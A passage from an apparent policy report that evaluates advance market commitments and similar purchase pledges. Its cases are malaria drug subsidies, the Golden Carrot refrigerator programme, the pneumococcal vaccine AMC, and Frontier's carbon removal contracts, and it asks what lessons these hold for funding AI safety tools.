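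The Global Fund also replaced the negotiated maximum prices with a competitive tender, which cut suppliers' prices by about 30%. Suppose a course of treatment used to cost $1 at the factory. With a 95% subsidy, the importer paid 5 cents and the donors paid 95. After the tender, the course would cost 70 cents, and with a 70% subsidy the importer would pay 21 cents and the donors 49. The tender saved donors money and softened the effect of the lower subsidy on importers. Because it changed how suppliers competed rather than how they made the drug, most of the saving probably came from lower profit margins, though production costs may also have fallen.

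Akulayi and colleagues followed five of the countries until 2014 or 2015. At least 70% of private sellers stocked quality-assured ACTs in Kenya, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda, but only 11% did in Madagascar. Prices held steady or fell further in Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda but rose in Kenya and Madagascar. The subsidy rate alone cannot explain this pattern, because Madagascar never lowered its rate, while Uganda paid only 50% on adult packs for a time.

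ACTs still cost two to three times as much as the most popular older drug in every country except Tanzania, and they did not have more than half of the private market in any country. Five years of subsidised orders had greatly improved access, but ACTs could not compete on price without a subsidy.

### The Golden Carrot and the L Prize

Some funders have tried to get a better product, as well as a lower price, by including efficiency in the target. In 1991, 24 American electric utilities set up the Super Efficient Refrigerator Program, better known as the Golden Carrot, with just over $30 million. The refrigerator had to use at least 25% less electricity than the 1993 federal standard allowed and work without CFCs, the ozone-depleting chemicals that manufacturers had to give up by January 1996. Fourteen manufacturers sent proposals, and in June 1993 the utilities chose Whirlpool over the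 other finalist, Frigidaire. Lee and Conger (1996) evaluated the results in *Market Transformation*.

Whirlpool promised to supply 250,000 refrigerators for the $30 million Golden Carrot award, and the utilities paid as units sold in their territories, according to EcoMotion, a consultancy. That works out at about $120 per refrigerator. The award was in effect an advance market commitment with a single supplier, though press reports called it a prize.

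Whirlpool's model beat the standard by nearly 30% and went on sale more than 18 months before the CFC deadline. A company representative said that many of the technologies were already in development but that the programme brought them into production much earlier.

Retail prices varied. Dealers who saw price as an obstacle reported a premium of $150 to $400 over a comparable refrigerator, while others charged little or nothing extra. Lee and Conger found that the model made up about 14% of participating dealers' sales in its category. They estimated that this share would have been 30% with no premium and that each additional $100 lowered it by about 10 percentage points. These estimates are rough because they come from a simple regression on dealers' own estimates. The evaluators also found signs that some dealers charged more for refrigerators on which Whirlpool was already receiving the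 incentive.

Whirlpool sold an almost identical refrigerator, the Energy-Wise, outside the utilities' territories from 1995. BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refigerators* reported that it cost $1,500 and sold poorly, and that Whirlpool suspended nationwide sales. The subsidised version stayed on sale in the utilities' territories. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the subsidy supported sales without making the refrigerator cheap enough to sell unsubsidised.

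The programme may have had more effect on other models. In mid-1993 no major manufacturer made a refrigerator that beat the new standard by 25%. By January 1996, buyers could choose from over 75 such models without CFCs. Frigidaire used some advances from its losing design in its own products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Cool $30 Million*. But in Lee and Conger's data on large side-by-side models, average efficiency improved by about 5% a year both before the 1993 standard had any influence and after the programme began. Almost half of the improvement between 1988 and 1996 came as the standard took effect.

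Whirlpool's spokesman doubted that the change would last, because the company could easily remove the efficient components once the programme ended. A stricter legal standard would prevent that. In an earlier evaluation, one participant in the negotiations over the next federal standard said that people had cited the Whirlpool model as proof that an efficient refrigerator without CFCs was affordable to produce. If the programme helped to tighten the standard, it affected every manufacturer, including those that never sought the award.

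The US Department of Energy's L Prize offered $10 million for an LED replacement for the 60-watt light bulb. The lamp had to produce more than 900 lumens from less than 10 watts and last at least 25,000 hours. Philips won in 2011. The department had suggested a retail price of $22 in the first year, falling to $8 by the third, but did not require these prices. The winning lamp went on sale in 2012 for $50 to $60 before rebates. A year later Cree, an American rival, was selling a 60-watt replacement for about $13, with less accurate colours than the L Prize required. LED lamps soon became cheap and common, but manufacturers around the world were already improving them, so it is hard to credit the prize with much of the fall in price.

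### When nobody can make the product yet

Whirlpool and Philips were developing products close to existing technology. The American biofuel mandate also assured demand for cellulosic ethanol, which was far from existing technology, but the mandate brought in corn ethanol and very little cellulosic ethanol. The 2007 law required 100 million gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2010, rising to 16 billion in 2022, but the Environmental Protection Agency had to reduce the 2010 requirement to 6.5 million gallons.

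The learning curve helps explain why. It starts from a product that somebody already makes, and each doubling of output lowers the cost. Producers of cellulosic ethanol had hardly any commercial output to learn from because, as Clancy and colleagues point out, their process was not ready to scale up.

The guarantee was also weaker than it looked. Whenever projected production fell short, the agency was legally required to lower the requirement to match and to let fuel suppliers buy credits instead of some of the fuel. A company considering building the first large plant could not be sure that the demand in the original schedule would exist when the plant opened. This makes it harder to tell how much a firmer guarantee would have achieved.

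The growth of corn ethanol also does not show that the mandate made the fuel cheaper. Producers could have met the required volume without lowering their costs. High oil prices made ethanol more attractive to fuel suppliers in those years, so some of the expansion would probably have happened without the mandate.

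## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. The American company Wyeth had sold Prevnar, a vaccine against seven strains, in rich countries since 2000. The vaccine took nine years to reach any country poor enough to qualify for help from Gavi, a partnership of governments, UN agencies, foundations and manufacturers that pays for vaccines in poorer countries.

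Prevnar was expensive, and it left out strains that cause 12% to 25% of serious pneumococcal infections in poor countries. By 2007, two vaccines that covered more strains were in late-stage trials. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had one against ten strains. Wyeth had one against thirteen, which Pfizer acquired when it bought Wyeth.

Snyder, Begor and Berndt explain in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* that attention moved from malaria to pneumococcus because pneumococcal disease was so severe and a nearly finished vaccine could show results quickly. Kremer and colleagues point out that politics tends to favour such targets, because firms with a product close to market have more reason to lobby and politicians may not want to spend effort on a success that arrives after they have left office. Because the vaccine was nearly finished, the pilot could test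 whether an AMC speeds up supply but could provide little evidence on whether one can bring about an invention.

### The contract

Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged the $1.5 billion in February 2007 and signed the legal agreements in June 2009. The first manufacturers signed supply contracts in March 2010. Each contract required the manufacturer to supply up to a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi wanted 200 million doses a year for the 73 eligible countries, so a manufacturer's share of the fund was its annual doses divided by 200 million.

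GSK and Pfizer each offered 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target, so each could collect 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid a top-up of $3.50 on each early dose, which brought the manufacturer's revenue to $7 a dose. The $225 million covered about 64 million doses, or a little over two years of full deliveries. For the remaining eight years, roughly, the manufacturer received only the tail price of $3.50 or less. Averaged over all 300 million doses in the contract, the top-up came to 75 cents a dose (own arithmetic).

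The $1.5 billion paid only for the top-up. Gavi's general budget covered most of the other $3.50 a dose, and the poorest countries contributed 20 cents. Snyder and colleagues calculated in 2011 that Gavi would need $6.3 billion if manufacturers supplied the full 200 million doses a year for ten years. Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* shows that only $74 million of the $448 million it sent to UNICEF to buy the vaccine in 2019 came from the AMC fund. Stop Pneumonia's *The promise of reduced dose pneumococcal vaccination for children* puts the total cost to Gavi between 2009 and 2020 at $4 billion, more than for any other vaccine.

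Despite the commitment, the manufacturers also carried the risk of low demand. They had to supply whatever countries ordered, up to the agreed amount, but Gavi did not have to order anything. To reassure GSK, UNICEF promised to buy at least 20% of the committed supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. On a contract for 30 million doses a year, that guaranteed the sale of 13.5 million doses out of 300 million (own arithmetic). In a model of this market by Snyder and colleagues, a manufacturer that considers full demand and no demand equally likely refuses the deal, but it supplies the full target when UNICEF's small guarantees are added.

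*The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation of the design by the consultancy Dalberg, reports interviews with four registered manufacturers. Three agreed that the donors' legally binding pledges were essential, but they would all have strongly preferred guaranteed purchases.

In the same model, a sole manufacturer supplies 200 million doses a year with the rule tying money to capacity, and only 55 million without it. But if two manufacturers compete for the fund, they supply 187 million doses a year even without the rule. Since two manufacturers did sign up, the rule may have added little, though the designers could not count on a second manufacturer.

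### Doses, coverage and prices

Manufacturers signed contracts in five rounds. The Serum Institute of India's annual volume in the table is this report's own calculation, based on the company's 5% share of the fund.

| Signed | Manufacturer and doses a year | Money from the fund |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK 30 million, Pfizer 30 million | $450 million |
| December 2011 | GSK 18 million, Pfizer 18 million | $270 million |
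| July 2013 | GSK 24 million, Pfizer 26 million | $375 million |
| April 2018 | Pfizer 19 million | $142.5 million |
| 2020 | Serum Institute 10 million | $75 million |

UNICEF ordered 7 million doses in 2010, 100 million in 2014 and 164 million in 2016, the highest figure of the decade. Orders in 2019 were 161 million, and Precision Vaccinations (2021) reports that they fell to 139 million in 2020. They never reached the 200 million that Gavi had wanted by 2015. Even so, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine by the end of 2019. The share of children in the eligible countries who received all three doses rose from 1% in 2010 to 48% in 2018.

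Coverage has continued to rise since the pilot ended. *Historic Milestone*, a July 2026 statement by Secure PCV, a group that promotes the vaccine, puts 2025 coverage at 71% worldwide and 70% in Africa. India reached 97%. Twenty-three low- and middle-income countries, including China, Egypt and Viet Nam, still do not offer the vaccine. Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026) reports that coverage across a range of vaccines averaged 65% in the 57 countries Gavi now supports, equal to the rest of the world for the first time. But Gavi has not raised all the money it needs for 2026 to 2030.

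The price fell slowly at first. GSK and Pfizer both bid the maximum of $3.50 in the first two rounds. Pfizer then lowered its price in steps to $2.90 by 2019, a cut of 17%, while GSK stopped at $3.05. After 2014, Pfizer's reductions applied only to four-dose vials, and a single-dose vial still cost $3.30. A second outcome evaluation, commissioned by Gavi to review the whole pilot, found that multi-dose vials were key to lowering the cost per dose. Part of the price cut therefore probably came from lower supply costs rather than lower profit margins.

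The Serum Institute brought a larger price reduction. WHO approved its ten-strain vaccine for purchase by UN agencies in December 2019, and the company offered it to low-income countries at about $2 a dose. By July 2026 it was charging $1.55 for the multi-dose version, less than half the original price ceiling. Kremer and colleagues note that this vaccine is somewhat cheaper to make than the earlier ones.

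The AMC deserves only part of the credit for that. The Serum Institute had been developing the vaccine since 2008 with PATH, a non-profit health organisation, and with grants from the Gates Foundation, so it had substantial push funding long before it could collect any top-up. When the company qualified, the fund had $262 million left, and the company won $75 million of it (The Pharma Letter, *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF*, 2020). Kremer and colleagues think that the money held back for later entrants may have encouraged the company to continue.

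Secure PCV's *Whats New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) reports that only nine low- and middle-income countries were using the cheapest vaccine, though India was one of them. Gavi had foreseen this difficulty in its 2019 report, which said that a new manufacturer could probably offer its lowest price only once it was selling large volumes, and that countries might not switch until they saw that price.

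### What would have happened without it

Kremer and colleagues credit the vaccine with saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Gavi's 2019 report forecasts that the roll-out would avert a similar number of future deaths by 2020. The first outcome evaluation, Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), estimated that vaccination had averted 230,000 to 290,000 deaths through 2015 and would avert over 3 million by 2030 if it continued. The donors had originally hoped to avert 7 million. Boston Consulting Group attributed the difference to lower estimates of how many children the disease kills, since coverage was largely on schedule.

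These estimates compare having the vaccine with not having it. They would measure the effect of the AMC only if Gavi countries would otherwise have had no pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no valid counterfactual for the AMC. Nobody knows what prices Gavi would have paid without it, how much push funding donors would have provided, or when the vaccines would have arrived.

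The AMC almost certainly did not bring forward the first two vaccines. Both came out on the schedule their makers had expected before the scheme began, and Boston Consulting Group found that it had very little influence on research. The second evaluation found no evidence that the AMC sped up other vaccines in development, though the scheme did encourage the existing suppliers to develop multi-dose vials. Any large benefit must therefore have come from getting finished vaccines to poor countries sooner.

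Those vaccines arrived unusually fast, reaching Gavi countries about one year after rich countries, compared with nine years for Prevnar. To estimate how much the AMC contributed, Kremer and colleagues used rotavirus vaccine as a comparison. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and Gavi paid for the vaccine over a similar period without an AMC.

For each year after a vaccine's introduction, Kremer and colleagues divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide. If 20% of children in Gavi countries and 40% of children worldwide had received the vaccine, the ratio would be one half. The ratio reached one almost five years sooner for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. They calculated that Gavi countries would have vaccinated 67 million fewer infants against pneumococcus if the ratio had risen as slowly as it did for rotavirus vaccine. At three doses per child and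 0.063 healthy life-years saved per dose, the loss would have been over 12 million healthy life-years.

They had sensible reasons for choosing rotavirus. Of the other vaccines Gavi was introducing, three were older products, few rich countries used the one for yellow fever, and the one for human papillomavirus (HPV) went to older children, who are harder to reach. But a single comparison cannot show that the AMC caused the difference. In 2011, Snyder, one of Kremer's co-authors, and his colleagues had warned that a shift in funding priorities and early doubts about safety in developing countries might have slowed the rotavirus vaccine. The calculation also counts from 2008 for the pneumococcal vaccine, although Prevnar had then been on sale for eight years and health ministries had had time to learn about it.

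Pneumococcal vaccine also benefited from earlier campaigns that had made governments aware of the disease, and from a strong WHO recommendation. By March 2015 Gavi had spent $1.184 billion of its own money on the vaccine, on top of $851 million from the AMC fund, so the rotavirus comparison cannot separate the effect of the AMC's design from that of higher spending. Boston Consulting Group concluded that the AMC had clearly contributed to the results but that they could not be credited to it alone, and declined to calculate a return on the $1.5 billion.

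Kremer and colleagues argue that the AMC would have been worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of speeding up vaccination. Whether that is true depends on what else the donors could have bought. Suppose the AMC cost $1.5 billion plus $4.50 for each extra dose and its delivery. WHO's benchmark for a highly cost-effective programme in these countries was $1,638 per healthy life-year in 2009. At that benchmark, the AMC was worth its cost if it saved about 8% of the 12 million life-years in the rotavirus comparison. If another programme could have saved a healthy life-year for $500, the AMC would have had to save about 29%. At $150, the AMC would not have been worth its cost even if it had saved all 12 million (own arithmetic).

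The evidence is mixed on whether the AMC led companies to build more factory capacity. GSK opened a $411 million plant in Singapore in 2009 that could make 300 million doses a year. Dalberg found that the company appeared to have started planning the plant, with low-income markets in mind, before discussions about the AMC began. Pfizer seems to have decided to invest for Gavi countries only after the donors announced the scheme, so there is no record of what it would have done otherwise. Boston Consulting Group concluded that both companies had already planned some expansion and expanded further in response to the AMC.

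Both evaluations also found that countries adopted the vaccine quickly. Fifty-three Gavi countries introduced it in six years, compared with 19 over the equivalent period for rotavirus vaccine and 19 for the vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis. The second evaluation used the Hib, rotavirus and HPV vaccines to estimate what would have happened without the AMC, and concluded that the AMC had probably raised coverage. It also noted that demand might have been high anyway because the disease kills so many children.

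### Shortages and late competition

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) accepted that the AMC had increased supply but thought it had served manufacturers better than patients. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. The shortages delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it.

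MSF blames supply agreements based on forecasts that were lower than actual demand. Boston Consulting Group instead says that in the first three rounds UNICEF deliberately ordered less than Gavi's forecasts called for, to keep money for a third manufacturer, and that GSK and Pfizer therefore expanded less aggressively than they might have. The second evaluation found that the forecasts were too optimistic over the pilot as a whole, which made manufacturers less confident in them.

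UNICEF had held back orders for a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute, but it did not qualify until the pilot's final year. By then GSK and Pfizer had won 82% of the fund and had faced little pressure on price. MSF quotes the Serum Institute's executive director, who had predicted that large companies would take nearly all the money, with "maybe a few crumbs left for us". MSF also objected that the scheme did not transfer technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The second evaluation also found that the AMC was relatively ineffective at encouraging price competition, probably because of the Serum Institute's late arrival and the design of the subsidy.

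Holding money back therefore did more harm than good during the first ten years, because some children waited longer for a vaccine and the competition that was supposed to compensate for this came very late. The Serum Institute's lower prices may still make up for the delay if more countries switch to its vaccine.

### Countries left out

MSF wanted a plan for countries that had grown too rich for Gavi's support, and for those that had never qualified. Gavi had already partly provided for the first group in 2010, when its board allowed every country eligible in 2003 to keep buying on the AMC's terms after losing support, though such a country must pay the whole tail price itself. The second group had no such protection, and around 2019, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose. Kremer and colleagues agree that including more countries could have saved more lives,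 but suspect that manufacturers would have demanded a higher price to protect their sales elsewhere.

Some eligible countries also adopted the vaccine late. India, by far the most populous Gavi country, did not start using it until 2017, and then only in five states. Kremer and colleagues estimate that full participation by India could have increased the number of children vaccinated under the AMC by 53%. They calculate that an increase of less than 5% in the number of vaccinated children would have been enough to justify abolishing the 20-cent co-payment. They do not know whether the co-payment was the reason for India's late and limited adoption.

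### Whether the donors paid too much

MSF's main complaint was the price. It believed a ceiling below $3.50 might still have attracted manufacturers, and it wanted future schemes to require companies to disclose their costs.

Dalberg's estimates partly support this. It judged that a manufacturer needed a return of 10% to 20% a year to take part, and in most of its scenarios the companies earned at least that much. A company with low production costs that sold 750 million doses at $3.50 would have reached that range without the top-up. GSK eventually contracted to supply 720 million doses and Pfizer 930 million. Without the top-up, a company with high costs would have reached the range only if it was paid at least $4 a dose and had invested no more than $150 million.

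The donors wanted both suppliers, so that a problem at one factory would not stop vaccination, and they wanted a single price ceiling for all suppliers. A ceiling high enough for the company with higher costs would overpay the other. The designers also had little evidence of what price manufacturers would accept. Manufacturers had proposed $10 to $20 a dose in early discussions, but that may have been a bargaining position. Dalberg's simulation, based on what the designers knew at the time, estimated only a 60% chance that a high-cost manufacturer would accept $3.50.

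Kremer and colleagues argue for offering too much rather than too little by comparing the money a lower price would save with the health it would put at risk. Lowering the price from $3.50 to $2 would have saved $1.50 a dose. If saving a healthy life-year elsewhere costs $1,638, that $1.50 would save about 0.0009 of one, while a dose of the vaccine saves 0.063. The money saved is therefore worth about 1.5% of the dose's health benefit, so the lower price is a mistake if it carries more than a 1.5% risk that manufacturers refuse to supply. In their example, that risk is 4%.

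If the donors could save a healthy life-year elsewhere for $500, the acceptable risk of refusal would rise to 5.4%, and at $150 it would be 25.4%. At the AMC's initial prices, the vaccine saved a healthy life-year for about $83, so another vaccine programme might well have been a good use of the savings. The calculation also treats a refusal as final. In practice, the donors could have offered $2 and raised the price if the offer was refused, which would have delayed the vaccine rather than prevented it.

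Manufacturers had reasons to hold out for more than the cost of production. They had to pay for new factories, and a very low price for poor countries might have led richer ones to demand discounts. Kremer and colleagues still concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less than $3.50. Both signed up at that price, although one probably had much higher costs than the other, and both kept supplying the vaccine after the price fell.

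## Frontier and the purchase of carbon removal

Gavi was already buying vaccines for poor countries when the pneumococcal commitment began, so manufacturers knew who their customer would be. Companies that permanently remove carbon dioxide from the air had almost no customers. They store the gas in rock, in seawater or deep underground, and the buyer receives only a certificate to set against its own emissions. In an interview for DT Next's *Nascent market*, Frontier's Hannah Bebbington said that carbon removal "doesn't necessarily have a natural buyer" and that this made it hard to start a company in the field.

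Without buyers, a supplier struggles to finance its first plant, and without a plant it cannot show that its method works or find out how cheap it could become. *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026), a review of the carbon dioxide removal (CDR) market, calls this a catch-22 because buyers want confidence in a supplier before they commit, but suppliers need commitments to build that confidence.

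Stripe, Google's parent company Alphabet, the e-commerce company Shopify, Meta and the consultancy McKinsey launched Frontier in April 2022 to commit money in advance to buying carbon removal. Frontier said the five companies had pledged a combined $925 million by 2030. In 2023, Autodesk, H&M Group, JPMorgan Chase and Workday promised another $100 million.

### Choosing suppliers without a specification

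Each member decides how much to spend each year, and Frontier pools the money into one budget. Stripe owns Frontier, but Frontier's staff arrange purchases for all the members, with help from more than 60 outside reviewers. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* lists the criteria. A method must store carbon for more than 1,000 years, and it needs a path to costing less than $100 a ton and to removing more than half a billion tons a year. A method that costs $1,000 a ton today can therefore qualify if the reviewers believe its cost will fall far enough.

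Young companies can apply for a prepurchase or a research grant. A company that has tested its method outside the laboratory and could deliver at least 10,000 tons within five years can apply for an offtake agreement. Some suppliers move from a prepurchase to an offtake. In 2024, Frontier's buyers made a small prepurchase from NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns organic waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns. NULIFE had delivered more than half of that order when it won a $44.2 million offtake in December 2025, according to Frontier (2025).

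Under the pneumococcal scheme, any manufacturer whose vaccine met the published specification could bid for a share of the fund, and all faced the same price ceiling. Frontier, by contrast, has no common price, and its *Apply* states that meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee a purchase. Staff also consider whether the team can deliver, whether the purchase would diversify the portfolio and whether buying now would speed up the field.

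Frontier also rules out entire methods, including biochar, a charcoal-like material that Rink says made up 80% of the durable carbon removal delivered in 2025. Frontier is therefore passing up most of the tons on sale today in favour of methods it thinks have more potential. It also excludes biogas plants with carbon capture, yet its buyers signed a contract in November 2025 with Reverion, which captures carbon from biogas. Frontier may have made an exception because Reverion uses an unusual fuel cell.

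Negotiating each price separately lets Frontier's buyers support expensive methods without overpaying for cheaper ones. Heirloom, which captures carbon dioxide directly from the air, got $989 a ton, while CO280, which captures it at paper mills, accepted $214. A common price of $989 would have paid CO280 more than four times what it was willing to take, and one of $214 would have excluded nearly every other supplier. The pneumococcal scheme, which had only two manufacturers, had a milder version of this problem.

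Frontier is not an AMC in the strict sense because it does not promise to buy from every supplier that qualifies. An engineer who starts a carbon removal company today has no claim on Frontier's money unless the staff choose her, however well her machine works. She has to guess what they will want in five years as well as whether her idea is any good, which weakens her incentive to start. Frontier does resemble an AMC in that its members pledged the money in advance and pay most of it on delivery.

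The looser design may suit AI safety tools better than the vaccine design would. Frontier's members could commit money to a field before anyone could define the product precisely, because they trusted experts to recognise a good one. The drawback is that suppliers must trust the experts too.

### What an offtake contract promises

*Publishing Frontier's offtake agreement template* (Bebbington 2024) explains the contract clause by clause. The contract fixes the price and the number of tons before the supplier builds its plant, which largely removes the hold-up problem. The buyers pay only after an independent issuer has verified the tons and put the credits on a public registry.

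The supplier may deliver less than it promised as long as it exceeds a minimum quantity. If it falls below the minimum, the buyers can leave the contract, but they normally get no damages. Frontier chose these lenient terms because many suppliers are small start-ups building something for the first time, and large penalties would deter founders and lenders.

The contract is meant to help the supplier borrow. If buyers have signed for a plant's entire output, a lender no longer has to worry about demand. The plant might still fail to work, and Bebbington accepts that suppliers must manage that risk in other ways. Rink found that more than 70% of suppliers looking for finance wanted it within three to six months, and that about two thirds or more considered grants and subsidies a priority. Suppliers still need push funding, even with a promise of payment on delivery.

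Frontier's standard contract also has no tail price. A supplier only has to offer Frontier's buyers the first chance at its later tons, on terms it proposes. Some contracts go further. Frontier says its contract with Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste underground, gives the buyers options on future tons at lower prices. But under the standard terms, a supplier whose costs fall sharply with Frontier's help will pass on the saving only if competition or hard bargaining forces it to.

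### Tons contracted and tons delivered

By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had contracted to buy 1,835,427 tons of carbon removal for $679 million, or about $370 a ton (calculated for this report, as are the other per-ton prices and percentages below unless a source is named). Frontier's *Progress* puts deliveries at 91,837 tons, 5% of the amount contracted. The share delivered was much smaller in 2024, when Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal* counted 1,716 tons delivered out of nearly 600,000.

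Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) reports that seven suppliers delivered about 23,000 tons in 2025, roughly twice the 2024 total, and forecasts more than 50,000 tons for 2026. Suppliers delivered 63,800 tons between November 2025 and October 2026, so they have probably met that forecast already.

Deliveries are low partly because many contracts have not started. CO280 and Arbor, for example, will not deliver until 2028. But Frontier's *Annual update 2025* (2026) reports that many suppliers were late in 2025 or delivered less than they promised. Some had trouble keeping their equipment working as they scaled up, and others had to wait for registries to verify the carbon they had removed or for underground storage to open.

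The update's construction figures are more encouraging. Frontier's suppliers began building capacity to remove 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year in 2024, and another 1.4 million tons a year in 2025. If all these projects work as planned, they could remove more in one year than Frontier's buyers have contracted for so far.

Even then, the direct effect on the climate would be tiny. At $370 a ton, the whole $1.8 billion would buy about 4.9 million tons, less than 1% of what Frontier wants each method to be able to remove every year. The purchases are worthwhile mainly if they lead to cheaper methods that others will pay to use on a much larger scale.

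It is hard to know how much of the industry's growth Frontier caused. By Frontier's count, the number of companies working on carbon removal rose from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds in 2026. Frontier's *Annual update 2024* reports that its buyers were the first customer for 26 of the 33 companies with prepurchases, and the first to sign an offtake in nine of the 11 offtake deals arranged by then. They were also first in five of the seven offtakes in 2025. Without Frontier, these companies might still have found buyers later, and Microsoft was buying far more carbon removal than Frontier in the same years. Frontier's influence was probably greatest in small fields such as ocean alkalinity enhancement, where it arranged one of the first commercial deals.

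### The second round

In June 2026 Frontier announced another $915 million from buyers including Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and the AI company Anthropic. Three of Frontier's five founders are on that list, but the other two, Meta and McKinsey, are not. Frontier did not say the list was complete, so others may have contributed, and McKinsey's logo is still on Frontier's website. Meta's logo is not, and Meta was also missing from the list of buyers when Frontier (2024) announced $80 million of contracts with CO280 and CREW.

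Twidale notes in *Big Tech-backed coalition for carbon removal increases funding by $915 million* that Frontier did not disclose how much each company had pledged. The founders' $925 million, the $100 million from 2023 and the new $915 million add up to $1.94 billion, but Frontier gives its total as $1.8 billion. Frontier did not explain the difference in its announcement, but one or more members may have reduced an earlier pledge. Such a reduction would not affect suppliers with signed contracts, but it might affect someone who started a company because of the original pledge.

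### Whether prices have fallen

The table below groups some of Frontier's larger contracts by method. Most of the figures come from Frontier's announcements. Those for Eion and Reverion are from Bush (2026), those for Phlair from EnkiAI's *DAC Advance Market Commitments, Frontier Alliance's $62 M Phlair & Hafslund Offtakes*, and those for 44.01 from Gulam (2026), in *Oman's 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals*. The last column gives Frontier's projections of what each method could cost at very large scale. All except CREW's date from June 2026.

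| Method and supplier | Signed | Contract price per ton | Projected cost per ton at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass: Charm Industrial | May 2023 | $473 | $60–200 |
| Biomass: Vaulted Deep | May 2024 | $382 | $60–200 |
| Biomass: CO280 | December 2024 | $214 | $60–200 |
| Biomass: Arbor | July 2025 | $353 | $60–200 |
| Biomass: Reverion | November 2025 | $427 | $60–200 |
| Biomass: NULIFE | December 2025 | $362 | $60–200 |
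| Direct air capture: CarbonCapture | November 2023 | $440 | $200–300 |
| Direct air capture: Heirloom | November 2023 | $989 | $200–300 |
| Direct air capture: Phlair | 2025 | $651 | $200–300 |
| Crushed rock on farmland: Lithos | December 2023 | $370 | $75–200 |
| Crushed rock on farmland: Eion | March 2025 | $419 | $75–200 |
| Minerals added to seawater: Planetary | August 2025 | $272 | $70–200 |
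| Minerals added to wastewater: CREW | December 2024 | $447 | Under $100 |
| Mineralisation underground: 44.01 | October 2026 | $559 | Not given |

Prices have not clearly fallen for any of these methods. Among the biomass suppliers, CO280 was the cheapest in 2024, and all three that signed in 2025 charged more. Bio-oil, which both Charm and NULIFE store underground, is the most likely candidate for a real reduction. NULIFE's price was 23% lower than Charm's had been two and a half years earlier. But the two companies use different processes, so NULIFE may have started with a cheaper one.

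For direct air capture, the 2025 price falls between two prices that Frontier's buyers agreed on the same day in 2023, so it is weak evidence of a trend. For crushed rock, the later price is 13% higher than the earlier one, but this is also weak evidence, because the table must be missing at least one cheaper contract. Frontier's *Purchasing perspectives* gives an average offtake price of $362 for crushed rock, which is below both prices in the table.

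A contract price is also an imperfect guide to what carbon removal costs. Because the price is fixed for several years, a supplier that learns to work more cheaply keeps the saving until it signs its next contract. A supplier might also accept a loss on its first big contract to attract investors. A series of contracts with the same supplier would be a better guide, but no company appears in the table twice. Suppliers have delivered only 5% of the tons, so they have had little chance to learn. Even at a 20% learning rate, a method would need almost six doublings of output to go from $370 a ton to $100.

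The projections are engineering estimates, and some have already risen. When Frontier (2025) announced the Planetary deal, it expected that adding minerals to seawater could eventually cost $50 to $160 a ton. Ten months later, it estimated $70 to $200. In January 2026 Frontier was increasingly confident that spreading ground rock in piles to absorb carbon dioxide could cost less than $80 a ton, but by June it projected $80 to $120. Its estimate for direct air capture is $200 to $300 a ton, well above its $100 criterion.

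Frontier (2025) also thinks Arbor could get below $100, because Arbor's equipment should produce roughly ten times as much for every two- to threefold increase in size. That is a plausible reason to expect economies of scale, but Arbor has not opened its first commercial plant yet. Rink doubts that prices across the market are moving towards $100 and expects each method to settle at its own price.

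So far, Frontier has helped to create suppliers but has not been shown to make carbon removal cheaper. People who want a similar fund to cut the price of AI safety tools therefore can't yet cite Frontier as a success on price, though it is too early to call it a failure.

### Microsoft's retreat

Frontier is the second-largest buyer of durable carbon removal, after Microsoft. S&P Global put Microsoft's purchases at more than 36.4 million tons and Frontier's at about 1.8 million. Rink calculates that Microsoft accounted for 78.5% of all the tons buyers had disclosed by April 2026.

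That month, Microsoft employees told carbon removal developers that the company was suspending its purchases, according to a Bloomberg report described in Exame's *Microsoft teria encerrado maior programa de créditos de carbono no mundo* (2026). In at least one case they gave a financial reason. A spokesperson denied that Microsoft had ended all purchases for good, and in June the company agreed to buy about 37,000 tons from Alt Carbon, an Indian supplier, as reported in Servan's *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat* (2026). But by August its purchases were down 80% on the same period a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Loupia's *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante et réduit de 80 %* (2026), which contrasts the drop with the $41 billion Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure between April and June.

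Microsoft's existing contracts still stand, and suppliers have yet to deliver most of those tons, so they did not lose everything at once. Giana Amador, head of the Carbon Removal Alliance, an industry group, made this point in Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026). The number of small buyers has also grown. Rink found that purchases by companies other than Microsoft and Frontier's members grew by an average of 151% a year between 2021 and 2025. These smaller buyers account for only 17% of the tons under contract but 90% of the tons delivered, largely because Microsoft and Frontier sign long contracts for plants that have not been built yet.

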